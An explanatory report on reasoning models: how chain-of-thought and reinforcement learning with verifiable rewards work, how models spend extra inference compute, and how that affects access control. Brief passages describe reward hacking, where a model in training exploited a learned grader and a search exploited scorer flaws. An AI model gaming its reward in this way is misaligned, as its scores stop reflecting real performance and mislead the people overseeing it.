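# Reasoning models: what extra computation at run time adds to AI capability, and what it does to control over access

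## What is a reasoning model, and how does it differ from earlier language models?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out lengthy reasoning before it gives its final answer. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, introduced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, and nearly every leading developer has since followed. The abilities of earlier language models depended almost entirely on how their developers had made them. With a reasoning model, success on a hard problem also depends on how much computation someone pays for while the model is running.

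### How a language model produces text

Language models work on short pieces of text called tokens. A common word is often one token, while a rare word is often several. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, producing text one token at a time. The model's parameters, which are billions of numbers in larger models, determine the probabilities it computes for each sequence.

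Developers set those parameters in two stages. During pre-training, a program feeds the model a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 45 trillion tokens of text and other data for its V4.1-Flash model. Post-training then adjusts the model to make it more useful, for instance by steering it toward answers that human raters prefer. Running the finished model on a task is called inference. Researchers distinguish training compute, the computation used to make a model, from inference compute, the computation used to run it. They count training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and usually compare amounts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because the numbers are so large.

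Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which every token passes through the same fixed stack of layers. Each token goes through as many layers when the model names the capital of France as when it multiplies two twelve-digit numbers. The computation per token rises as the text gets longer, because each layer uses information from all the earlier tokens, but it doesn't depend on how hard the question is. Earlier chatbots began their answers at once, so they used roughly the same computation on each word whether the problem was trivial or beyond them.

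A reasoning model has the same limit on computation per token as earlier language models, but it does more computation in total by producing many more tokens, often thousands, before the answer begins. Researchers call that text the reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

### Why written steps help

A language model's layers run in order, each working on the output of the one before, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps the model can perform before it produces a token. Some problems need more steps than that. One example is working out the final order of five cups from a list of a hundred shuffles. The order after each shuffle depends on the order before it, and there is no obvious way to skip the steps in between.

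*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that writing out intermediate steps lets a model do more computations one after another. Without those steps, the model's depth limits how many it can do in sequence. With T intermediate tokens, the limit grows with T. For example, a 100-layer model that answers immediately has applied 100 layers in sequence, while the same model after 1,000 tokens of working can have applied 100,000.

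Their proof compares transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision that answers directly can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰, which circuits of constant depth can solve however long the input grows. If the transformer can take T intermediate steps before answering, and its internal representations widen modestly as inputs lengthen, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer is still limited to problems in AC⁰.

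Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four tasks. One, modular addition, suits parallel computation. The other three probably require a long sequence of steps: combining permutations (the cups), repeated squaring, and evaluating a logic circuit. On these three, models without working needed great depth or failed, while models with working succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold. The theorem covers what some setting of the parameters could compute, but doesn't guarantee that training will find that setting.

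The steps help because the model reads its own output back in. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) describes how the written tokens hold partial sums, counters and flags that the model uses in its next pass, much as a person doing long division uses the digits already on the paper. With unlimited tokens and perfect copying to and from them, this loop could carry out any computation. Real models make copying errors and have a token budget, which is the most tokens they may read and write on one task.

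*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) explains why transformers can do serial work with a chain of thought but not without one. A fixed number of passes through the network cannot solve an inherently serial family of problems as the problems grow, but a number of passes that grows with the problem can. A chain of thought adds passes without changing the model's parameters. Anyone who wants to know what a model can do, including a regulator, therefore needs to know how long it will run as well as what its parameters are.

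### From a prompting trick to o1

At first nobody trained models to write out their reasoning steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got existing models to do so by changing the prompt. They put a few worked examples before each question, eight for most of the arithmetic tests. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the solution includes the step 5 + 6 = 11. They then gave the model a new problem, in which a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, the correct answer.

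On GSM8K, a collection of mathematics word problems, worked examples more than doubled the accuracy of OpenAI's largest GPT model and Google's largest PaLM model. The gain appeared only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly. On single-step problems, writing out the steps helped little or lowered accuracy.

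Two of their control experiments bear on why writing out the working helps. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before answering, as many as there were characters in the equation it needed. Accuracy was about the same as with no working, despite the extra tokens. In the other, the model gave its explanation after the answer, and that did not help either. Both results fit the account above, since dots carry no partial results forward and an explanation written after the answer cannot affect it.

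Written working also does not guarantee a correct answer. Wei and colleagues read 50 of one model's wrong solutions and found that 46% were nearly right, with only a minor error such as a miscalculation or a missing step. The rest were badly wrong. A longer chain has more steps where the model can make a mistake, which is one reason training a model to catch its own errors was an obvious next thing to try.

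Researchers had meanwhile found a cruder way to use inference compute, which was to generate many solutions and take the most common answer. This kind of voting raised the score of Minerva, a Google model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a mathematics benchmark, according to a 2026 lecture in Stanford's reinforcement learning course, CS224R. The gains flattened before 100 samples. The same lecture traces the idea back to poker and Go programs of 2017, which got much of their strength from searching ahead during play.

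OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company used reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and feedback, to improve the model's chain of thought, and the model learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and switch approach when one failed. OpenAI tested o1 on the 2024 AIME, a hard 15-question exam for strong American high-school students. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 12% of the problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when its most common answer from 64 attempts was used, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts.

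Two charts in the announcement drew as much attention as the scores. Both put o1's accuracy on AIME problems on the vertical axis, counting one attempt per problem, and both put compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis. One chart covers the compute for reinforcement learning, the other the compute at test time, when the model is working on the exam. In each, the points climb fairly steadily from left to right, so that over the range of the chart

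accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute),

where a and b are constants and every tenfold increase in compute adds about b percentage points. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), from a group that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, put this less flatteringly: compute has to grow exponentially for accuracy to grow in a straight line. The line must also bend eventually, since no exam score passes 100%.

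The test-time chart was the main novelty. Developers had always been able to improve a model by spending more on training it. The chart showed that a model could also do better by using more compute after training, an amount that whoever runs the model can in principle control. ARC Prize pointed out that a model with variable compute therefore has no single benchmark score, only a score at a given level of compute. OpenAI had not published efficiency figures. In ARC Prize's own trial, o1-preview, the early version released to the public, took an average of 4.2 minutes per puzzle, compared with 0.3 minutes for GPT-4o.

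The improvement was also uneven. Human raters strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning trace from users and showed them only a model-written summary. It listed competitive advantage among its reasons. A rival that can read the traces can train its own model on them, a practice called distillation.

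### Reasoning becomes the normal case

OpenAI's lead in reasoning models did not last. *State of AI* (2025), a year-end review by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports that o1 was the only reasoning model at the start of 2025 and that nearly every major lab had one by December. The firm considers DeepSeek's R1, released that January, the first reasoning model with downloadable parameters to challenge OpenAI's lead. It roughly estimates that reasoning multiplies the number of tokens per query by ten.

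The best models also improved faster over the same period. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one capability index, and finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The difference suggests that reasoning contributed, but the comparison can't isolate its effect. The record-setting models without reasoning date from March 2023 to February 2025, so the two rates come largely from different years, and developers were changing much else about their models in the meantime.

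Most developers now let customers choose how much effort a model puts into reasoning. OpenAI's developer guide lists settings from "none" to "max", though its GPT-6.2 Astra model does not accept "none". Depending on the problem, a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which the customer cannot see but pays for as output. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash takes an effort setting from 1 to 100. These settings control reasoning only loosely. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes the levels as relative guides that do not guarantee a particular number of tokens, and Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes five levels at which Claude models may still skip reasoning on an easy request.

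Reasoning models now do much of their work inside a harness instead of answering exam-style questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a harness as the code around a model that builds its prompts, calls tools such as a web browser, and keeps track of progress. Inside a harness, a model can reason, act, read the result and reason again without a person stepping in, and each round uses more inference compute.

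### Two routes to a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. People reach such models in one of two ways. Access control, meaning any rule or technical measure that determines who may use a model and for what, works very differently for each.

Most use of reasoning models goes through the developer's servers. Customers send and receive text, while the parameters stay on the company's machines. The company can therefore refuse customers, screen requests, hide the reasoning trace, limit how much reasoning effort a customer may buy, or withdraw the model. It can also offer the same capabilities to different people on different terms. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, top models it has since replaced, with the same capabilities, but allowed only participants in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, to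 use Mythos 5.1.

The alternative is to download the model, which is possible if the developer has published its parameters, or weights. Such a model is called open-weight. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* describes a recent example, a model with 552 billion parameters posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the MIT licence, which lets anyone download, modify and run it. The developer controls access only by deciding whether to publish. After that, copies run on other people's hardware, the developer sees none of the requests, and whoever runs the model sets the reasoning effort. Users are still limited by the law and the price of the machines. At one byte per parameter, that model's weights alone take up 552 gigabytes of memory.

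Inference compute affects access to AI because the machines cost money. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025) argued that if new capability came mainly from computation at run time, open-weight models and stolen weights would matter less, because every user would have to pay to run them. It also argued that laws which identify dangerous models by their training compute would miss some, because a model below the legal threshold could match one above it by running for longer. The paper appeared when developers seemed to be gaining little from larger pre-training runs, and both arguments assume that extra inference compute will continue to improve capability.

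The first question is what the extra computation adds, and on which tasks, since o1's charts cover a single exam whose answers a program can check. The second is whether the gains are a step toward general intelligence, the ability to handle most kinds of intellectual work, including unfamiliar kinds, or mainly better performance on problems that resemble the training. The third is whether anyone can still restrict access to the result, when people can get it either through a company's servers or from a file that anyone can copy.

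## How are models trained to reason, and how do they spend the extra computation?

OpenAI said it trained o1 with reinforcement learning, but it did not publish the method. Four months later, DeepSeek published its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which later appeared in *Nature*. The approach is now called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A model tries many solutions to each problem, and training pushes it toward those that an automatic check accepts. This only works on verifiable tasks, meaning tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a sum or code that comes with tests.

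### One step of training

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from V3-Base, a model that had only been pre-trained. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Using a fixed template, DeepSeek asked the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, between separate markers. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company gave the model no worked examples of good reasoning because it thought human examples might limit what the model tried.

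In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The answers to a question differed because software picks each token partly at random. A program then compared the final result of each mathematics answer with the known result, and ran each code answer on test cases. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Answers that followed the template earned a separate reward.

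The next calculation turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better an answer did than the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If two of eight answers are correct, and we ignore the template reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer then gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58.

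Training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare. A single correct answer among 16 has an advantage of about +3.87, but if 15 of the 16 are correct, each correct answer gets only about +0.26. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. The model therefore learns only from questions it already solves some of the time, which is one reason researchers dispute whether RLVR creates new abilities or draws out existing ones.

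Finally, the training step updates the parameters so that text with a positive advantage becomes more probable and text with a negative advantage becomes less probable. The whole answer shares one advantage, so if a correct solution includes a pointless detour, the update reinforces the detour too. Only repetition over many questions can average out such accidents.

A limit keeps any one update from changing the model too much. The quantity that training tries to increase is

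min(q × A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where A is the advantage, q is the new probability of the text divided by its old probability, and "clip" holds q between the two bounds. With ε at 0.2, making a good answer more than 1.2 times as probable as before earns nothing extra. DeepSeek used a much looser setting of 10 for R1, because a tight limit throws away the training signal from many tokens, though a loose one can make training unstable. There is also a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

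This procedure is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The older standard method trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict from a half-written answer how well it will turn out. This requires more memory and computation. Predicting this is also hard for long reasoning, since the first model may later contradict what it has written so far. GRPO omits the second model and uses the group's average as its baseline.

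Later work has kept the loop but changed its details. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a successor to GRPO called DAPO, which drops the penalty for drift, sets separate limits for positive and negative advantages, and weights every token equally instead of every answer. The paper itself proposes using a model already trained with RLVR to guide the training of the next one. In one of the 16 answers per question, the guide replaces individual tokens that the new model favoured but to which the guide assigns a low probability.

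### Why the check has to be simple

DeepSeek chose not to use another neural network to grade the reasoning, because a model in training tends to exploit flaws in its grader, a problem known as reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* includes an example from a run that used a neural network to grade helpfulness. The grader's scores kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming.

DeepSeek also tried two more ambitious methods, without success. The first was to grade every step of a solution, but it was hard to define a step or to check automatically whether one was right. The second was tree search, as used in programs that play Go. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and DeepSeek could not train a model to judge unfinished solutions well enough to guide the search.

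So DeepSeek took its reasoning problems from areas with clear answers: 26,000 from mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. It left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to tell whether they are correct. Writing is even harder to judge, and DeepSeek calls extending pure reinforcement learning to such tasks an open challenge.

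### What the training changed

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, the mathematics exam that OpenAI had used to test o1, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. *DeepSeek-R1* also tracks accuracy on a larger set of competition problems sorted by difficulty. The model soon reached 90% or more on the easier levels, and most of the later improvement came on the hardest level, where accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90%.

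Some of this gain could have come from memorised answers, since people discuss past exams online. DeepSeek removed training text that shared ten-word sequences with the test questions, but admits that this misses paraphrases. The 2025 AIME is a better check because it took place after the training. The finished R1 model solved 75% of it, so memorisation can explain only a small part of the gain.

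The answers also grew much longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although length was not part of the reward. This is probably because attempts in which the model checked its work or tried a second approach were more often correct, so training made them more common. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training, was used occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000.

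The model developed this behaviour only partly on its own, although DeepSeek presents it as entirely the model's own development. At training step 8,200, the company doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, which caused both length and accuracy to jump. The size of the base model also mattered. Early attempts with 7-billion and 16-billion-parameter models produced longer, mostly repetitive answers and no meaningful gain on the AIME.

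R1-Zero was awkward to use. It mixed English and Chinese in the same trace and was hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it in stages:

1. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. People rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces in a conversational style, and a model then rewrote more in the same way.
2. RLVR again, with an added reward for staying in one language.
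3. Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples. Around 600,000 were reasoning traces, mostly ones that had reached correct answers, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation. DeepSeek later used the same examples to train smaller models.
4. A final round of reinforcement learning that mixed checkable problems with learned scores for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used the learned preference scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, to limit reward hacking.

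These stages did little for mathematics. AIME accuracy dropped to 59.0% after the first stage and ended at 79.8%, about two points above R1-Zero. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to general requests, the score rose from 24.7 to 87.6. Most of the reasoning ability therefore came from RLVR on the base model, while the other stages mainly improved answers to general requests.

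DeepSeek wrote R1's early training examples in the first person because users find that voice more engaging. It warns that the first-person style of R1's traces reflects this engineering and should not be taken as a sign of human-like intelligence.

The training was cheap by the standards of the field. R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek puts the total for R1-Zero, the fine-tuning data and R1 at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That covers adding reasoning to an existing strong model, but not the far larger cost of pre-training V3-Base.

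### One long attempt or many short ones

A trained model can use extra compute to produce one longer trace (sequential, or serial, scaling), several separate attempts (parallel scaling), or a mixture of the two (hybrid scaling). These terms are used by Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*. Some systems let the user control both sequential and parallel scaling. The early version of OpenAI's o3 that ARC Prize tested had one setting for reasoning effort and another for the number of samples, according to its report *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*.

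R1 adjusts the length of its reasoning by itself, using more tokens on harder problems. On 366 problems from 2024 mathematics contests, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. It averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8% of the problems, while GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%.

*DeepSeek-R1* also tests whether GPT-4o could catch up with R1 by making more attempts. Sixteen attempts per problem used more tokens in total than R1 did, but voting among them barely helped. On the AIME, a vote over 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. DeepSeek argues that voting helps so little because separate attempts do not build on one another. That is surely part of the reason, but the two models were also trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of serial reasoning.

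Serial reasoning is slow because each token has to wait for the one before, while parallel attempts can run at the same time on different chips. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Longer traces gave more accuracy per token, but voting over parallel traces could reach the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster, so the better choice depends on whether tokens or time is more limited.

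Whether parallel attempts do better than one long attempt also depends on how many of their errors are shared. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) illustrates this with a simplified model in which one attempt with a standard budget is wrong about 16% of the time, and further thinking cannot reduce the error rate below 8%. Voting removes errors that differ between attempts but not those that all the attempts share. If a fifth of the errors are shared, voting can reduce the error rate to about 3%, and parallel attempts do better. If half are shared, voting cannot reduce it below about 8% either, and one long attempt does better at every budget plotted. The numbers are illustrative, but the comparison between the two minimum error rates applies generally.

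### Finding the right answer among many

Researchers measure the potential of repeated attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.1 and k = 20, this gives 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88, so a model that fails nine times in ten will usually produce at least one correct answer in 20 tries. This helps only if something can identify a correct answer among the 20.

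The formula can be badly wrong when p is an average over many problems. R1 succeeds in 79.8% of its attempts at AIME problems. If it had that chance on every problem, 64 attempts would almost always include a success. Its actual pass@64 is 90.0%, because it solves some problems nearly every time and others almost never.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* has a formula that allows for both this kind of correlation and an imperfect selector. Suppose that in a share ρ of cases all the attempts succeed or fail together, and that the selector finds a correct answer with probability r when there is one. The chance of ending up with a correct answer is then

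r × [ρp + (1 − ρ)(1 − (1 − p)^k)].

With p = 0.1, k = 20 and ρ = 0.5, a perfect selector succeeds 49% of the time, compared with 88% if the attempts were independent. If the selector finds the correct answer in only four out of five cases where there is one, the success rate falls to 39%. With unlimited attempts, a perfect selector would succeed 55% of the time.

Majority voting is the simplest way to choose among a model's attempts, and it needs no knowledge of the subject. The most common answer wins, even if it has less than half the votes. As the number of attempts grows, the winner becomes more likely to be the answer the model tends to give most often, right or wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, twenty attempts will almost certainly include the right answer, but a vote over enough attempts will nearly always choose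 the wrong one. A single attempt would be right 30% of the time, which is more often than such a vote.

Voting often makes a correct answer less likely on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models without reasoning training on 198 graduate-level science questions, comparing a vote over 64 samples with a single answer. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, because the questions that improved gained more than the others lost. Even on the questions where its samples agreed most, the weaker model's top answer was right only 28.6% of the time.

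These were multiple-choice questions, so wrong votes could be split among only a few options. When the answer is a number, wrong votes can scatter over many values, and a correct answer can win with a small share of the vote. Accuracy can also rise at first and then fall as votes are added. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reviews research that attributes this to a mixture of easy questions, where voting helps, and hard ones, where it hurts.

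Reasoning models, by contrast, have often not produced the right answer at all when their majority vote is wrong. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three open-weight reasoning models on 150 recent competition problems, with 16 answers to each problem. The most common answer was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was right in 87.7% of cases. Always picking the right answer when it was present would therefore have raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was present only 43% of the time, so better selection could not have fixed most of the errors.

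Ma and Zhang then tried to correct the vote with new evidence. Eight more reasoning attempts by the same model hardly ever overturned it. It worked better to have the model write eight programs to compute the answer, and to replace the vote if at least six agreed on a different result. This fixed about 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced no new ones. Adding a second, stronger model often helped too, but was no better than using the stronger model alone. The corrections came from a small number of questions, so the exact rates are uncertain.

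When an outside test can settle whether an answer is right, such as running a program against a full set of tests, most of pass@k (the share of problems where at least one of k attempts is correct) turns into usable accuracy. Elsewhere, developers train a model to score the answers, as OpenAI did for o1. But the harder a system searches for high scores, the more likely it is to find answers that score well without being good. DeepSeek worried about the same weakness in training.

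### Revising an answer and carrying on

A model can also revise an answer instead of starting over. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, found that asking existing models to correct themselves was largely ineffective, so they trained one to do it. Each training example showed up to four wrong answers followed by a right one, with the wrong answers chosen partly for their similarity to the right one so that the model would learn to edit. Its answers kept improving beyond the four rounds of revision it had trained on. But it had only seen wrong answers to revise, and it turned about 38% of its correct answers into incorrect ones. Snell and colleagues therefore used a vote or a learned scorer to choose among all the versions, instead of always taking the last one.

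Revision is safer when the model is responding to external feedback, such as a failed test or an error message. This feedback shows that a change is needed, which the model's own doubts do not reliably do. Coding agents in a harness mostly revise their work this way.

Any long process eventually runs into the limit on how much text a model can read at once. Cost is a problem well before that. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give the computation for one new token as roughly

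2N + 2 × layers × width × context length,

where N is the number of parameters and width is the size of the output of the part of each layer that looks back at earlier text. The second term grows with every token already written, so over a whole trace, doubling the length quadruples that part of the bill.

The usual remedy is to discard old text. Snell and colleagues did this crudely, by showing their model only its four latest attempts. A harness can instead have the model summarize its progress, delete the earlier working and continue from the summary. The total reasoning can then be far longer than the model can process at once. However, any detail missing from the summary is lost unless the model saved it in a file or can work it out again.

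### Dividing a fixed budget

In August 2024, a month before o1, Snell and colleagues published the first influential study of how to divide compute among the different ways of using it. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on high-school competition problems, which they sorted into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts.

The best strategy depended on the problem's difficulty. On easy problems, where a first attempt is often nearly right, spending the whole budget on successive revisions worked best. On harder problems, the best strategy was a mix of revisions and fresh attempts, which can take a different approach. Nothing helped much at the hardest level. Snell and colleagues also tested a search that scored partial solutions at each step and continued only the best. It helped on fairly hard problems, but its results on easy ones got worse as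 the budget grew, because it found solutions that exploited flaws in the scorer. Some of these solutions ended in repetitive filler, and others were only one or two steps long.

Choosing the strategy by difficulty level matched or beat the standard method, which takes the best-scoring of many independent attempts, with as little as a quarter of the compute. For instance, 64 samples could match the results of 256. That figure excludes the compute used to estimate each problem's difficulty, which took 2,048 samples in the experiment. The experiment therefore showed what good allocation could achieve, but the method was not yet practical.

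The study also tested whether inference compute can replace training compute. At equal total computation, the small model with extra inference often beat a model about 14 times larger on easy and medium problems, but the larger model did better on the hardest ones. Extra inference also became a less attractive substitute the more the model would be used, because a developer pays for training once but for inference on every query.

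Models trained with RLVR now do much of this themselves. They revise inside the trace and, like R1, write more on harder problems without anyone sorting the problems first. They still overthink easy questions, and researchers have tried to train models more directly to choose how much to reason. *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) used GRPO to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter model to begin each response by choosing no reasoning, brief reasoning or extended reasoning. Accuracy stayed close to that of the original model. Answers with no reasoning or brief reasoning were right more often than those with extended reasoning, which suggests that the model was choosing the shorter modes for easier problems.

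Other work tries to reduce the compute needed to judge difficulty. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) sets a penalty for using compute, finds the best amount for each training problem under that penalty, and trains a small network to predict that amount from features that take little compute to obtain. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) gives more samples to questions on which the model's uncertainty seems high. On average across five open-weight models, this worked better than giving every question the same number of samples, mostly when the budget was around four to eight samples per question. *ParaTempo* (2026) proposes reallocating compute during the run by stopping parallel attempts that have already settled on an answer and giving their compute to the rest.

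The gains depend on a signal that tracks difficulty, and signals that take little computation to obtain can fail. Bahuguna estimated that a perfect rule for how many votes to take on each science question would score 10 to 14 points higher than a single answer. Two obvious rules, one based on agreement among a few samples and the other on the model's uncertainty about each token, did no better than taking 64 votes every time.

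Models also can't necessarily divide a budget well among several problems. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models, including two versions of DeepSeek-V4, exams of five to 20 mathematics problems, with a single token budget for each exam. Each problem showed its point value, and the models could answer in any order or skip problems. They mostly worked from top to bottom and spent less on each later question, and the point values had almost no effect on this. On the 20-question exams, DeepSeek-V4 Flash did substantial work on fewer than five questions. Telling the models to plan first spread the effort more evenly but did not steer it toward the questions worth most.

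## How much capability does extra inference compute buy, and where does it stop helping?

In OpenAI's charts for o1, accuracy on one mathematics exam rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined how far that pattern extends. It gave many models much more compute than benchmarks normally allow, on many kinds of task. The extra compute added about 12 percentage points on two benchmarks and almost nothing on two others.

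### The AISI experiment

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested 12 OpenAI and Anthropic models on seven benchmarks, though no benchmark covered all 12. The main experiment ran six models, three generations each of GPT-5 and Claude Opus, on five benchmarks:

- FrontierMath: expert-level mathematics problems.
- Humanity's Last Exam: specialist questions from many academic fields.
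- TerminalBench: jobs carried out through a computer's command line.
- SWE-Bench Pro: changes to real software projects.
- HealthBench: medical conversations, from which the team took a hard subset.

The other two benchmarks tested cyberattack skills, using data from earlier AISI work.

Models could use 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on the main benchmarks and up to 100 million on the cyber benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues say this is 10 to 1,000 times the usual defaults. When the text passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the earlier part with a summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, but a separate model ended the run if three answers in a row were equivalent.

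Each model attempted each task ten times. In five runs, it was told only that its answer had been saved. In the other five, it was told whether each answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. Either way, a run counted as a success once any submitted answer was correct, even if the model later replaced it. The scores therefore measure whether a model can reach a correct answer within a budget, which is a looser standard than whether a user would have received that answer.

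The table shows the average gain across the six models when the budget rose from its usual level to the AISI limit, with both feedback conditions combined. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | AISI limit (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
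| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

Extra compute raised TerminalBench scores only slightly, but the usual budget was already so large that the experiment increased it by only 37%. Extrapolated to a tenfold increase, the gain is not far below that on FrontierMath, though this estimate is rough because it is based on such a small change in budget. HealthBench is a much clearer case of compute not helping, since 625 times the tokens added a third of a point.

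The margins of error on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are almost as wide as the gains. The FrontierMath gain is especially uncertain because the team used only 12 problems. Each is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is less than one and a half problems. Newer models may also have seen some of these problems in training, since they come from the public part of the benchmark.

### Where the curves flatten

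To see whether a model was still improving when it reached the limit, McFadyen and colleagues calculated

growth at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2,

which gives percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that went from 60% to 61% over the last doubling would have a growth of about 3.3. The team called anything below 1 weak.

All six models were still above that level on TerminalBench. All ten models tested on a set of 71 short hacking challenges were also above it, even at 50 million tokens. On the other cyber benchmark, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, seems to have got stuck early, while Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, leveled off after completing most of the steps. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled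 off first, and later ones generally kept improving. On HealthBench, all six leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

Performance can level off before a model runs out of budget, because the model stops producing new answers. On SWE-Bench Pro, when the model received feedback, 31% of runs ended because it kept giving the same wrong answer, and only 0.3% because it ran out of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, the figures were 46.2% and 4.2%. A better harness might have prompted the models to try something different, so McFadyen and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on what inference compute can achieve.

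### What newer models do with a large budget

Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, and the study divides their improvement into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs for the tasks within its reach. Reliability is the share of runs on those tasks that succeed. For example, a model that solves 60 of 100 tasks at least twice, and succeeds in four out of five runs on those 60, has a reach of 60% and a reliability of 80%.

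Reach increased with each generation on all six benchmarks in this part of the analysis, most strongly on FrontierMath and the hacking challenges. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four of the six, but not significantly on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. The overall pattern was the same when the team compared only tasks that every model could solve, which suggests that newer models don't look inefficient only because they take on harder tasks.

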